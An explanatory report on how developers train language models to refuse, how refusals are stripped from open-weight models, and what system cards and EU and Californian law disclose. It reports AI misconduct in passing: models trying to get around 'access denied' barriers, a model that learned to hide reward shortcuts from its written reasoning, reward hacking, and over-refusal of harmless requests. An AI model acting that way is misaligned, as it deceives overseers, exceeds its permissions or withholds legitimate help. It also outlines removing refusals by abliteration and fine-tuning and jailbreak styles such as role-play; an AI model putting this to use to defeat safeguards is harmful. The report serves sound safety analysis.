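# What AI developers disclose about safety training and the removal of refusals

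## How models are taught to refuse and why refusals can be removed

A large language model produces text one fragment at a time, using billions of stored numbers called weights to calculate each fragment. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been given further training. Safety training is the part of that further training meant to make a model decline harmful requests and behave acceptably. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, whether the request is harmful, such as one for help with a nerve agent, or harmless but similar to a harmful one.

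Some developers offer closed models, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting people use the model only through a service. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The refusals of an open-weight model are part of what the published weights encode, so anyone who has the weights can try to remove them. Any such model therefore raises three separate questions: whether it refuses, how hard the refusals are to remove, and how dangerous the model is without them.

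### From pretraining to refusal

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to refuse anything.

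Models usually learn to refuse in the next step, supervised fine-tuning, when the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. When an example request is harmful, the example answer is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing work from 2023, reports that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The research institute Ai2, which publishes its training data, used a similar proportion. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a family of open models, says that about 90,000 of the 2.27 million example prompts (4%) for the smaller reasoning model come from safety datasets.

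Ai2 also released the intermediate versions, so outsiders can measure what each stage did. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put harmful requests to them and had another model judge whether the answers gave substantive help. For the ordinary chat version with 7 billion parameters, the unsafe share on a benchmark called SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after the example answers, and finished at 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, it went from 35.4% to 4.8% and then back up to 9.8%. So the examples did nearly all the work, and later training gave some of it back. (These are rates of unsafe answers, not of refusals. A rambling reply that helps nobody counts as safe, which is probably why the base model does as well as it does.)

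Later training relies mostly on comparison and reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model receives a reward for answers that the second scores highly. *RISA* (2026) traces the approach through InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that combined example answers with this kind of reward, to direct preference optimisation. This method drops the second model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Some later methods replace human judgement with written principles. The model criticises and revises its own drafts, and the principles help set the reward.

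Reward training can have little to do with safety, though. In the preference stage for Olmo 3's reasoning models, about 6% of the 200,000 prompts came from safety datasets. Ai2 took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, so the pairs differed mainly in the quality of the reasoning. The final stage used roughly 100,000 prompts on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Ai2's own safety score for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model still rose at each stage, from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7. Latif and colleagues got mixed results for the same model. They found that preference training raised the rate of unsafe answers. Between the version trained on example answers and the final version, the rate fell slightly on SORRY-Bench (8.9% to 7.6%) but rose on AILuminate (13.8% to 15.3%), a disagreement that a developer's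 single safety score can hide.

The choice of training method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models in three ways: on example answers, on example answers with written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful, and on preferences. They then measured how many direct and disguised harmful requests got through, and how many harmless requests the models wrongly refused.

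| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered / harmless refused | Gemma-2-9B: harmful answered / harmless refused | Qwen3-8B: harmful answered / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Example answers | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preferences | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

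The harmless requests came from a set designed to look dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer mistaken refusals than this. But the trade-off is real, and it appears in large commercial models too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model of about 500 billion parameters, reports that the model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

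Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the pretraining text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual practice as simple filters that target particular web addresses or explicit profanity and remove a small amount of harmful content. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) instead proposes inserting safety reflections into the text at regular points. It argues that safety training that comes only at the end may change a model's behaviour without much changing what underlies that behaviour.

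Heavier filtering is meant instead to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether removing dangerous material from the pretraining text does this, even after long retraining meant to put the knowledge back. The evidence that Casper and colleagues review suggests that filtering can work for whole scientific domains, such as the biology relevant to weapons, though one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. Filtering doesn't seem to produce durable refusals.

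Some researchers now add a stage between pretraining and safety training, in which the model is trained on documents about how AI systems behave or should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing the models' own rules, and found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values depending on the rules in the documents. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training on documents depicting aligned or misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning training. The two studies used different documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but it is too early to count this stage as an established source of refusals.

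### Safeguards that do not travel with the weights

Developers of closed models commonly use separate filters to check each request and each answer, and either filter can block the exchange. They can also watch for misuse, enforce usage rules, and patch or withdraw the model. OpenAI, for example, restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm.

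Downloaded weights don't come with these safeguards. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worthwhile for honest users, but anyone running the model can leave it off. The developer also can't take the weights back. If OpenAI stopped hosting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, existing copies would still work.

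A developer's account of its "safeguards" therefore needs careful reading when the model is open-weight. The hosted service's low rate of harmful answers may depend heavily on its filters, in which case it does not show how the downloaded model will behave.

### Three routes around a refusal

The oldest way to get around refusals is prompting, which means wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally decline. Prompting works on both open and closed models. It does not change the model's weights, and its effect lasts only as long as the conversation.

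Developers use fine-tuning, or further training, to teach models to refuse, and fine-tuning on examples in which the model complies undoes that training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that a model's answer to a harmful request would open with a refusal. Across five models, this probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards. Several earlier studies found that fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals by accident. Closed models can also be affected because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but those developers can at least inspect what customers do.

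Abliteration, the newest of these routes, suppresses refusal by editing a model's weights or internal activations, without ordinary retraining. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, calls it "a fine-tuning-free weight edit". It needs no examples of harmful answers. A defence against one route may do little against another. In one test that Young cites, abliteration still succeeded 79–98% of the time on models with defences designed to withstand fine-tuning, compared with 99% with no defence.

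### The single-direction finding

Abliteration grew out of basic research. While a language model processes text, it represents each fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction among those numbers, roughly as "north-east" is a direction on a map, except that the map has thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated whether refusal has such a direction in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

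In each model, the researchers found a single direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless requests and controlled refusal. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that it could not provide them because yoga is potentially harmful. Erasing part of a model might stop refusals merely by breaking something, so the refusals caused by adding the direction are better evidence that it has to do with refusal itself.

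The researchers could also make the change permanent by editing the model's weights, using less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the edited models scored close to the originals on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy consistently dropped on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, perhaps because many of its questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

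The refusal rates that developers publish can depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers often supply and that the model receives before the user's message. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with Meta's default instructions and to 79.9% without them. The instructions made little difference for Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues reasonably reported both figures because anyone who has the weights can leave the instructions out.

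One plausible reason that refusal depends on so little of the model is that developers add it late, as a thin layer on top of what pretraining built. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed Olmo 3 through its training and compared its representation of moral content, which lets the model judge whether an action is right or wrong, with the direction that governs refusal. The moral representation was almost in its final form by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated it once without rebuilding it. The refusal direction had only a faint precursor in the base model. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate on the test requests from 25% to zero and barely changed moral judgement (0.73, against 0.75 before).

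That result would explain why an edit can remove refusals while leaving the rest of the model intact, but the evidence for it is limited. The model refused only a quarter of the test requests to begin with, so its refusal rate had little room to drop, and the causal tests of what refusal depends on come from one model. By the same method, refusal in Llama drew on moral content much more broadly.

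### What later work disputes

The 2024 paper warned that its finding might not hold for larger, closed or future models, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Later work has examined both points.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different places in the text. After a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals), the model can still represent the request as harmful. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar split in one multilingual model, where the signal for harm appears in the middle layers and the change that produces the refusal comes late, in an almost unrelated direction. A model can therefore detect harm equally well in several languages and still refuse unevenly across them.

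Researchers also disagree about how many directions control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a different search method and found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, as well as whole regions in which every direction controls it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked beyond safety to other kinds of refusal, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. They compared 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions differed, some of them sharply.

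Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mostly changed how it refused. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found something similar in a single model, where strengthening one direction made refusals about the model's own nature use the vocabulary of content safety, but the model kept refusing. Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Erasing a direction drawn from all 11 categories suppressed refusals broadly.

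The geometry of refusal matters less for removal than one might expect. Young points out that even if a model represents refusal in many dimensions, removing it may not require many directions, and removal by fine-tuning doesn't depend on the geometry at all. The "single direction" is a good first approximation for the chat models of 2024. There is far more evidence for the broader conclusion, that people with the weights can strip out most refusals cheaply, than for any particular account of where refusal sits. Training could change how easily refusals are removed. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on examples with written reasoning spread refusal more gradually through the layers of two of their three models. No method they tried achieved all three of their goals: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that a developer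 can still correct with small edits. Direct tests are needed to show whether newer models resist removal.

### Three claims that do not imply one another

A developer that releases a model can claim that the model refuses, that its refusals are hard to remove, or that the model is not dangerous without them. These claims are easy to confuse, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model called Alder, which refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful test requests. Someone outside the company edits the weights and repeats the test, and Alder refuses only 40. Its residual refusal, the share of harmful test requests that a model still refuses after an attempt to remove its refusals, is 4%. The first test did not show how easily the refusals could be removed.

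The edited Alder may still be harmless. If people attempting a dangerous laboratory task do no better with it than with a search engine, the company can truthfully claim that Alder is not dangerous even without its refusals, although the stranger removed them in an afternoon.

Suppose instead that Alder still refuses 900 of the 1,000 requests after every attempt to remove its refusals. This result shows that the refusals are hard to remove, but it doesn't measure what the model could do without them. If the pretraining text included detailed material on pathogens, Alder would be dangerous without its refusals, and safety would depend on nobody finding a better removal method or spending more on an existing one. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance can only make removal more expensive.

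A model whose refusals are hard to remove may still refuse few harmful requests. Suppose Alder declined only the 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests that were about one subject, and kept declining exactly those after every edit. Its refusals would be very hard to remove, but it would answer the other 900 requests. A small, weak Alder might have no refusal training and still be harmless, because it wouldn't be capable of giving dangerous help.

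Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A test of the model as released can show that it refuses. To show that the refusals are hard to remove, somebody has to try to remove them and report how hard they tried. The claim about danger requires testing what the model can do once it no longer refuses. The method of removal can make this test misleading, since a clumsy edit may damage the model and make it look less capable than it is. Compliance can also change with little change in competence. In one experiment that Young cites, an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

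Some developers distinguish between whether a model refuses harmful requests, whether those refusals are durable, and what the model can do without them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the release of the company's open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company tested the safeguards of both models as shipped and claimed that they refuse, but said that for open weights "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". It then fine-tuned versions that comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It found that they gave no new uplift (extra help to someone attempting a harmful task) compared with open-weight models already available, and it based the release on this finding. The finding doesn't show that the models are not dangerous, because they could match existing models that are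 themselves dangerous.

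## What developers publish about safety training and what the law requires

Thinking Machines explained why it released Inkling without relying on refusals, but it disclosed very little about how it taught the model to refuse. When developers disclose this, they usually do so in the system card, or model card, which they publish with a model to describe its testing, safeguards and risks. A reader who wants to understand a model's refusals would look there for the training method, the data, the rules the developer tried to teach, and when in training it taught them. Known failures and refusal scores would give some idea of how well the training worked.

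### The Inkling card as an example

Thinking Machines Lab published the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) with the model's weights on July 15, 2026. Its training section has three short entries, on the types of data, where they came from and how the company cleaned them. That section mentions safety once, as a possible purpose of filtering. The safety section is longer but nearly all about testing, including tests of versions with refusals suppressed. Only one sentence there is about anything the company did to the model itself: "We applied mitigations to reduce risks before release."

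A reader of the card can't tell whether Inkling's mitigations are training on example refusals, reward training, filtered pretraining text or some mixture. The difference matters for altered copies because the effects of filtering can sometimes survive retraining that would remove refusals.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), which follows a European Union template, adds a little detail. Under "other sources of data", the company wrote that it works with vendors and experts on "specialty datasets, e.g. safety", but it did not give the size of these datasets or describe their contents. It also disclosed that its own models and other companies' models generated some training examples, but not whether any of those examples were refusals. If any were refusals from another company's model, Inkling may have learned that company's judgement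 about what to refuse.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs. It links to a document on training data, in which he found "almost nothing of interest".

The company acknowledges in the card that Inkling occasionally complies when a user presents a harmful request as role-play or phrases it indirectly, and it advises developers to put separate filters around the model. The card doesn't include a rate for these failures or the subjects they involve.

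The card gives three scores from two public benchmarks instead of a description. FORTRESS, from the company Scale AI, pairs expert-written requests about topics such as weapons and terrorism with harmless requests on similar subjects. StrongREJECT consists of forbidden questions, and its grader scores both whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is. Thinking Machines Lab also ran both benchmarks on competing models, and did the same for its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), published two weeks later. Higher scores are better in every column of this selection.

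| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | 77.3% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
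| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

StrongREJECT barely distinguishes between the 17 models on the two cards, which all scored between 97.4% and 99.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Inkling on StrongREJECT but scored less than half as high as Inkling on the adversarial part of FORTRESS. If Thinking Machines had published only the StrongREJECT scores, the two models would have looked equally safe.

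FORTRESS is more informative, but the comparison is between different kinds of systems. Claude Fable 5 is a closed model, and Anthropic adds safeguards around it on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards may account for much of its very high adversarial score and very low benign score. Inkling's scores are meaningful for people who download it only if the model was tested alone, and the card doesn't describe the set-up in enough detail to confirm that it was.

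Inkling's reasoning effort is adjustable, but the company gave scores only for a setting of 0.99. The card also has no margins of error, no breakdown by subject and no description of the system prompt, which greatly affected refusal rates in Arditi and colleagues' tests of Llama 2. The company says it paid attention to whether safe behaviour held up across text, audio and images, but it published no separate scores for each.

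Even perfect documentation of these tests would not show how a model was trained. Two models trained in quite different ways could both score 78% at release and behave very differently after a few hours of fine-tuning.

The Inkling-Small card shows how little the written description of safety depends on the test results. Its safety section repeats the text of the larger model's card with only the name changed, including the sentence about mitigations, even though the smaller model had a larger shortfall on adversarial requests (28.4 points, compared with 22.0).

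### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is far longer and gives much more detail about method. OpenAI teaches its models the Model Spec, its published document of rules and principles, through many varied examples of how the principles apply to real situations. It also trains the model against attacks written by other models, including GPT-Red. OpenAI describes reasoning training as part of safety training, since a model that reasons before it answers can consult the rules it has learned.

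The card is vaguer about the stage of training at which each measure is applied. OpenAI writes that its alignment work ranges from choosing what goes into the pretraining data to grading answers during reinforcement learning, but does not say what it changed in the pretraining data. It is more specific about users under 18, whose rules it moved into post-training (everything after pretraining) for Astra, so that the model itself applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic role-play. OpenAI also trained Astra to accept an adjustable boundary, so that it can refuse a broader range of requests with both harmful and harmless uses when OpenAI's systems flag a user as potentially high-risk.

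OpenAI has become less open about its training data. For GPT-5.6, it named the public internet, outside partners, and its users, trainers and researchers as sources, and said that it used safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content. For GPT-6 Astra, it wrote only one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a processing pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information. OpenAI may well still do everything it described before, but the newer card omits those details. Neither passage gives the number of safety examples.

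OpenAI's refusal tests are more useful than Inkling's for judging training, because OpenAI ran them without the separate filters that protect its hosted service. In one test, attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and OpenAI measured how often Astra refused. Half the prompts came from an attacker model whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of training, so a high score is some evidence that Astra learned more than a list of known tricks. The comparison with earlier models favors Astra, though, because OpenAI told the attackers to defeat those earlier models, and it acknowledges that they were bound to do badly as a result.

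In a second test, attackers could read Astra's replies and change tactics over several turns. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. This standard is stricter than an average refusal rate and better reflects the threat from a patient attacker, who needs only one unsafe answer.

The card also reports failure rates, mostly for behavior other than refusal. When Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, it tried to get around it in 19% of trials, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions planted in outside material got past Astra's safeguards in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios when the attacker had 15 attempts. OpenAI warns that it chose hard cases for many of its tests, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also warns that changes to its policies, graders and test sets make scores from different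 cards hard to compare.

OpenAI's next card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on November 17 and records a setback. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews most of the large system cards, notes OpenAI's statement that it saw the models become easier to jailbreak and then adjusted their refusal boundaries. He approves of the plain admission but adds that the adjustment only partly made up for the problem.

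SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same conditions. SecureBio, an outside evaluator that works on biological risks, reported this to OpenAI and then received an updated variant that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a customer would not have noticed the problem, and a published score for the whole service would not have shown the gap in the training. The fix took days, which suggests that OpenAI can change refusals on a given subject quickly and late in development. SecureBio's summary does not explain how OpenAI made the change.

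Anthropic publishes the rules it teaches, in a document it calls a constitution, and says it uses the document at several stages of training. Its cards give less detail about the training. The card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, named human feedback, Constitutional AI (training guided by written principles) and the training of character traits, but gave no quantities. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of the 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training section of the newest card, from November 2026, and those of earlier cards.

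Anthropic discloses problems that arose during training. The November card has a section on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly, and another on how the model behaves when a task is impossible.

A difference in refusals between Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos measures Fable's added safeguards rather than any difference in safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents the two as configurations of one model. Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The arrangement continues in version 5.2, where organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

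### Google's accidental penalty

Google has published an unusually concrete account of a training mistake. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, meaning getting the reward without doing the work as intended. The penalty also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning.

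With the penalty, shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had learned, at least in part, to leave the shortcuts out of its reasoning. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The error is a good argument for disclosing how training works, although it concerned shortcuts and so isn't evidence about refusals. A developer that penalised harmful-sounding reasoning in safety training could in principle get the same effect, and the model's reasoning would look cleaner while its behaviour improved much less. Outsiders couldn't detect this from final refusal scores, and could suspect it only if they knew what the developer had rewarded and penalised.

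Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 outlines the model's safety training in general terms. Google filtered the pretraining data, trained the model on example answers to adversarial prompts, and then used reinforcement learning with feedback from people and from other models used as critics. The report lists the kinds of content the model should not produce. It gives many safety results only as changes from an older Gemini model, without the underlying rates.

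### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the most informative reports to compare are about models that now have successors. These reports show what each company has been willing to publish, but it may disclose more or less about later models.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is among the fullest accounts of safety training from a large company. Meta trained the models on example answers and then on preferences, using both adversarial prompts and borderline ones, which sound harmful but deserve an answer. It found that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe. Other developers can use this finding, as can people trying to judge a small model whose developer says nothing about its data. Meta also described attack styles that had worked for its testers, such as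 role-play and gradual escalation.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is short. It states a refusal policy in a few lines, under which the model should decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes but should not refuse merely because a subject is controversial. It names supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning as training methods, with hardly any detail. The share of harmful requests that Grok 4 answered was close to zero on most of xAI's tests and noticeably higher on a test of harmful tasks for agents.

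DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both release open-weight models, have each described a specific method of safety training. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek said it collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a second model, which supplied a safety reward. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a loop of three models. One rewrites harmful prompts to make them more persuasive, the model in training answers them, and a third judges the answers. The starting prompts came from people and covered risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination.

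Openness about training is not a reliable sign of strong refusals. DeepSeek gave a count of its safety data for R1, which most American developers don't do, yet the later DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest adversarial FORTRESS score on the Inkling card. This is weak evidence, since R1 and V4 Pro are different models.

The next table sets the accounts side by side.

| Developer and model | Method | Data | Rules taught | Stage | Known failures | Refusal scores |
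|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, Inkling (2026) | Not described | "Specialty datasets", no size | Not given | Not given | Role-play and indirect requests, no rates | Three, from public benchmarks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Worked examples, attacker models | No amounts | Published Model Spec | Partly described | Several, with rates | Own tests, without filters |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Named briefly | General sources, no safety amounts | Principles named; fuller constitution published later | Not broken down | Several, at length | Own tests |
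| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Outlined | Types of prompt, no amounts | Content policies listed | Outlined | Attacks through planted instructions | Often only as changes |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Described | Types and relative shares | Categories of harm | Described | Styles of attack that worked | Harmful answers and mistaken refusals |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Named only | General sources | Short refusal policy | Little detail | Harmful agent tasks | Own and public tests |
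| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | Described | 106,000 labelled prompts | Outlined | Reinforcement learning | Weakness to jailbreaks | With and without outside filters |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 (2025) | Described | Origin of prompts, no size | Categories of harm | Reinforcement learning | Lower scores under some attacks | By type of attack |

The companies seem more willing to publish scores than to disclose how many safety examples they use and what kind. Ai2 released Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions, which shows that fuller disclosure is possible.

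### Reasons for withholding detail

Competition is the obvious reason developers disclose little, since rivals can easily copy training recipes that were expensive to develop. This reason is weak for simple facts about safety data, such as the number or proportion of refusals, because they wouldn't help a rival build a stronger model. It is stronger for training methods. OpenAI says that the reasoning training that makes its models more capable also helps them follow safety rules, so a full account of its safety training would reveal much of how it improves capability.

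Developers also worry about helping attackers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) as a safety issue, and argues in particular for protecting exact reasoning traces for cybersecurity reasons. The same concern could extend to safety training, since an attacker who knew exactly which kinds of jailbreak a developer had trained against could concentrate on the others.

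This argument is somewhat persuasive for closed models but very weak for models with public weights. Attackers can remove refusals from the latter through abliteration or fine-tuning on compliant answers without knowing how the developer trained them. For these models, keeping the training secret mainly withholds information from customers and researchers, who have more use for it than attackers do.

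Developers can describe their safety training without publishing attack prompts. OpenAI disclosed that it trained Astra against attacker models and tested it on one held out of training, but it did not publish the attacks. Thinking Machines could have named the stages at which it trained Inkling to refuse and the approximate number of examples without making the refusals easier to remove. The case for secrecy is strongest for exact prompts, filter settings and unpatched weaknesses, which developers can share in confidence with a regulator or an outside evaluator.

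### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A group led from Stanford University scores AI companies on disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, giving each company one point for each of 100 items on which it discloses enough. Wan, Klyman and colleagues, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

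The fall is partly due to changes in measurement. Between the two editions, the researchers revised the items, set stricter standards for some of them, and added companies that disclose little. The fall therefore doesn't show that the same companies became a third less open in a year.

Only a minority of the items concern safety training. The original 2023 list covered whether a developer discloses how it filters harmful data, which behaviours it permits, restricts and prohibits, and what measures it takes against risks. Separate items covered whether it demonstrates those measures and whether it evaluates them. A developer can therefore score highly by disclosing a lot about its data sources, computing and distribution but little about refusals. The index also measures only disclosure, so a developer that described poor safety training would still earn the points.

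### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content on an official template, which is why Thinking Machines produced one for Inkling. The template has sections for public datasets, licensed and other private data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, as well as questions about copyright and illegal content. It has no question about safety training, so Thinking Machines put its remark about safety datasets in the box for anything not covered elsewhere.

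The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request but the public does not see. It must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. For a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable and far-reaching models, the developer must add a detailed description, where applicable, of its adversarial testing and of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Safety training falls within those words, so European law requires developers of these models to describe it, but only to regulators.

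The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Inkling appears to be close to that threshold. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of text). Inkling uses 41 billion parameters at a time, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives its pretraining data as 45 trillion tokens. Multiplying these gives about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the threshold, but the estimate is rough enough that the true figure could be on either side. The Act exempts open-source models from the technical documentation requirement unless they pose systemic risk, so a small difference in computing could decide whether Thinking Machines has to explain its unnamed mitigations to anyone.

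The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Thinking Machines ticked "No" on the template's question about whether it was a signatory.

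For a model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that describes the model, its risks and the measures taken against them. The report includes the principles the developer wants the model to follow and the topics on which it should refuse. One safety measure the code lists as an example is fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Under the code, safety measures should also hold up under pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. A developer of an open-weight model would find this very hard to achieve with refusals alone.

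Signatories publish a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

The code is also the only one of these texts I would expect to matter for versions without refusals.

The code commits signatories to give independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safety measures, "such as the helpful-only model version", where one exists. A helpful-only model is one made to comply with requests. Developers need not give this access for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable. The code also calls for outside evaluation before release, with exceptions, including one for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. These commitments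 do not require developers to tell the public how they made a version without refusals or how that version behaved.

### What the American state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about nine times the estimate for Inkling's pretraining. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

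Developers covered by the law must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require these developers to use outside evaluators or give them any particular kind of access.

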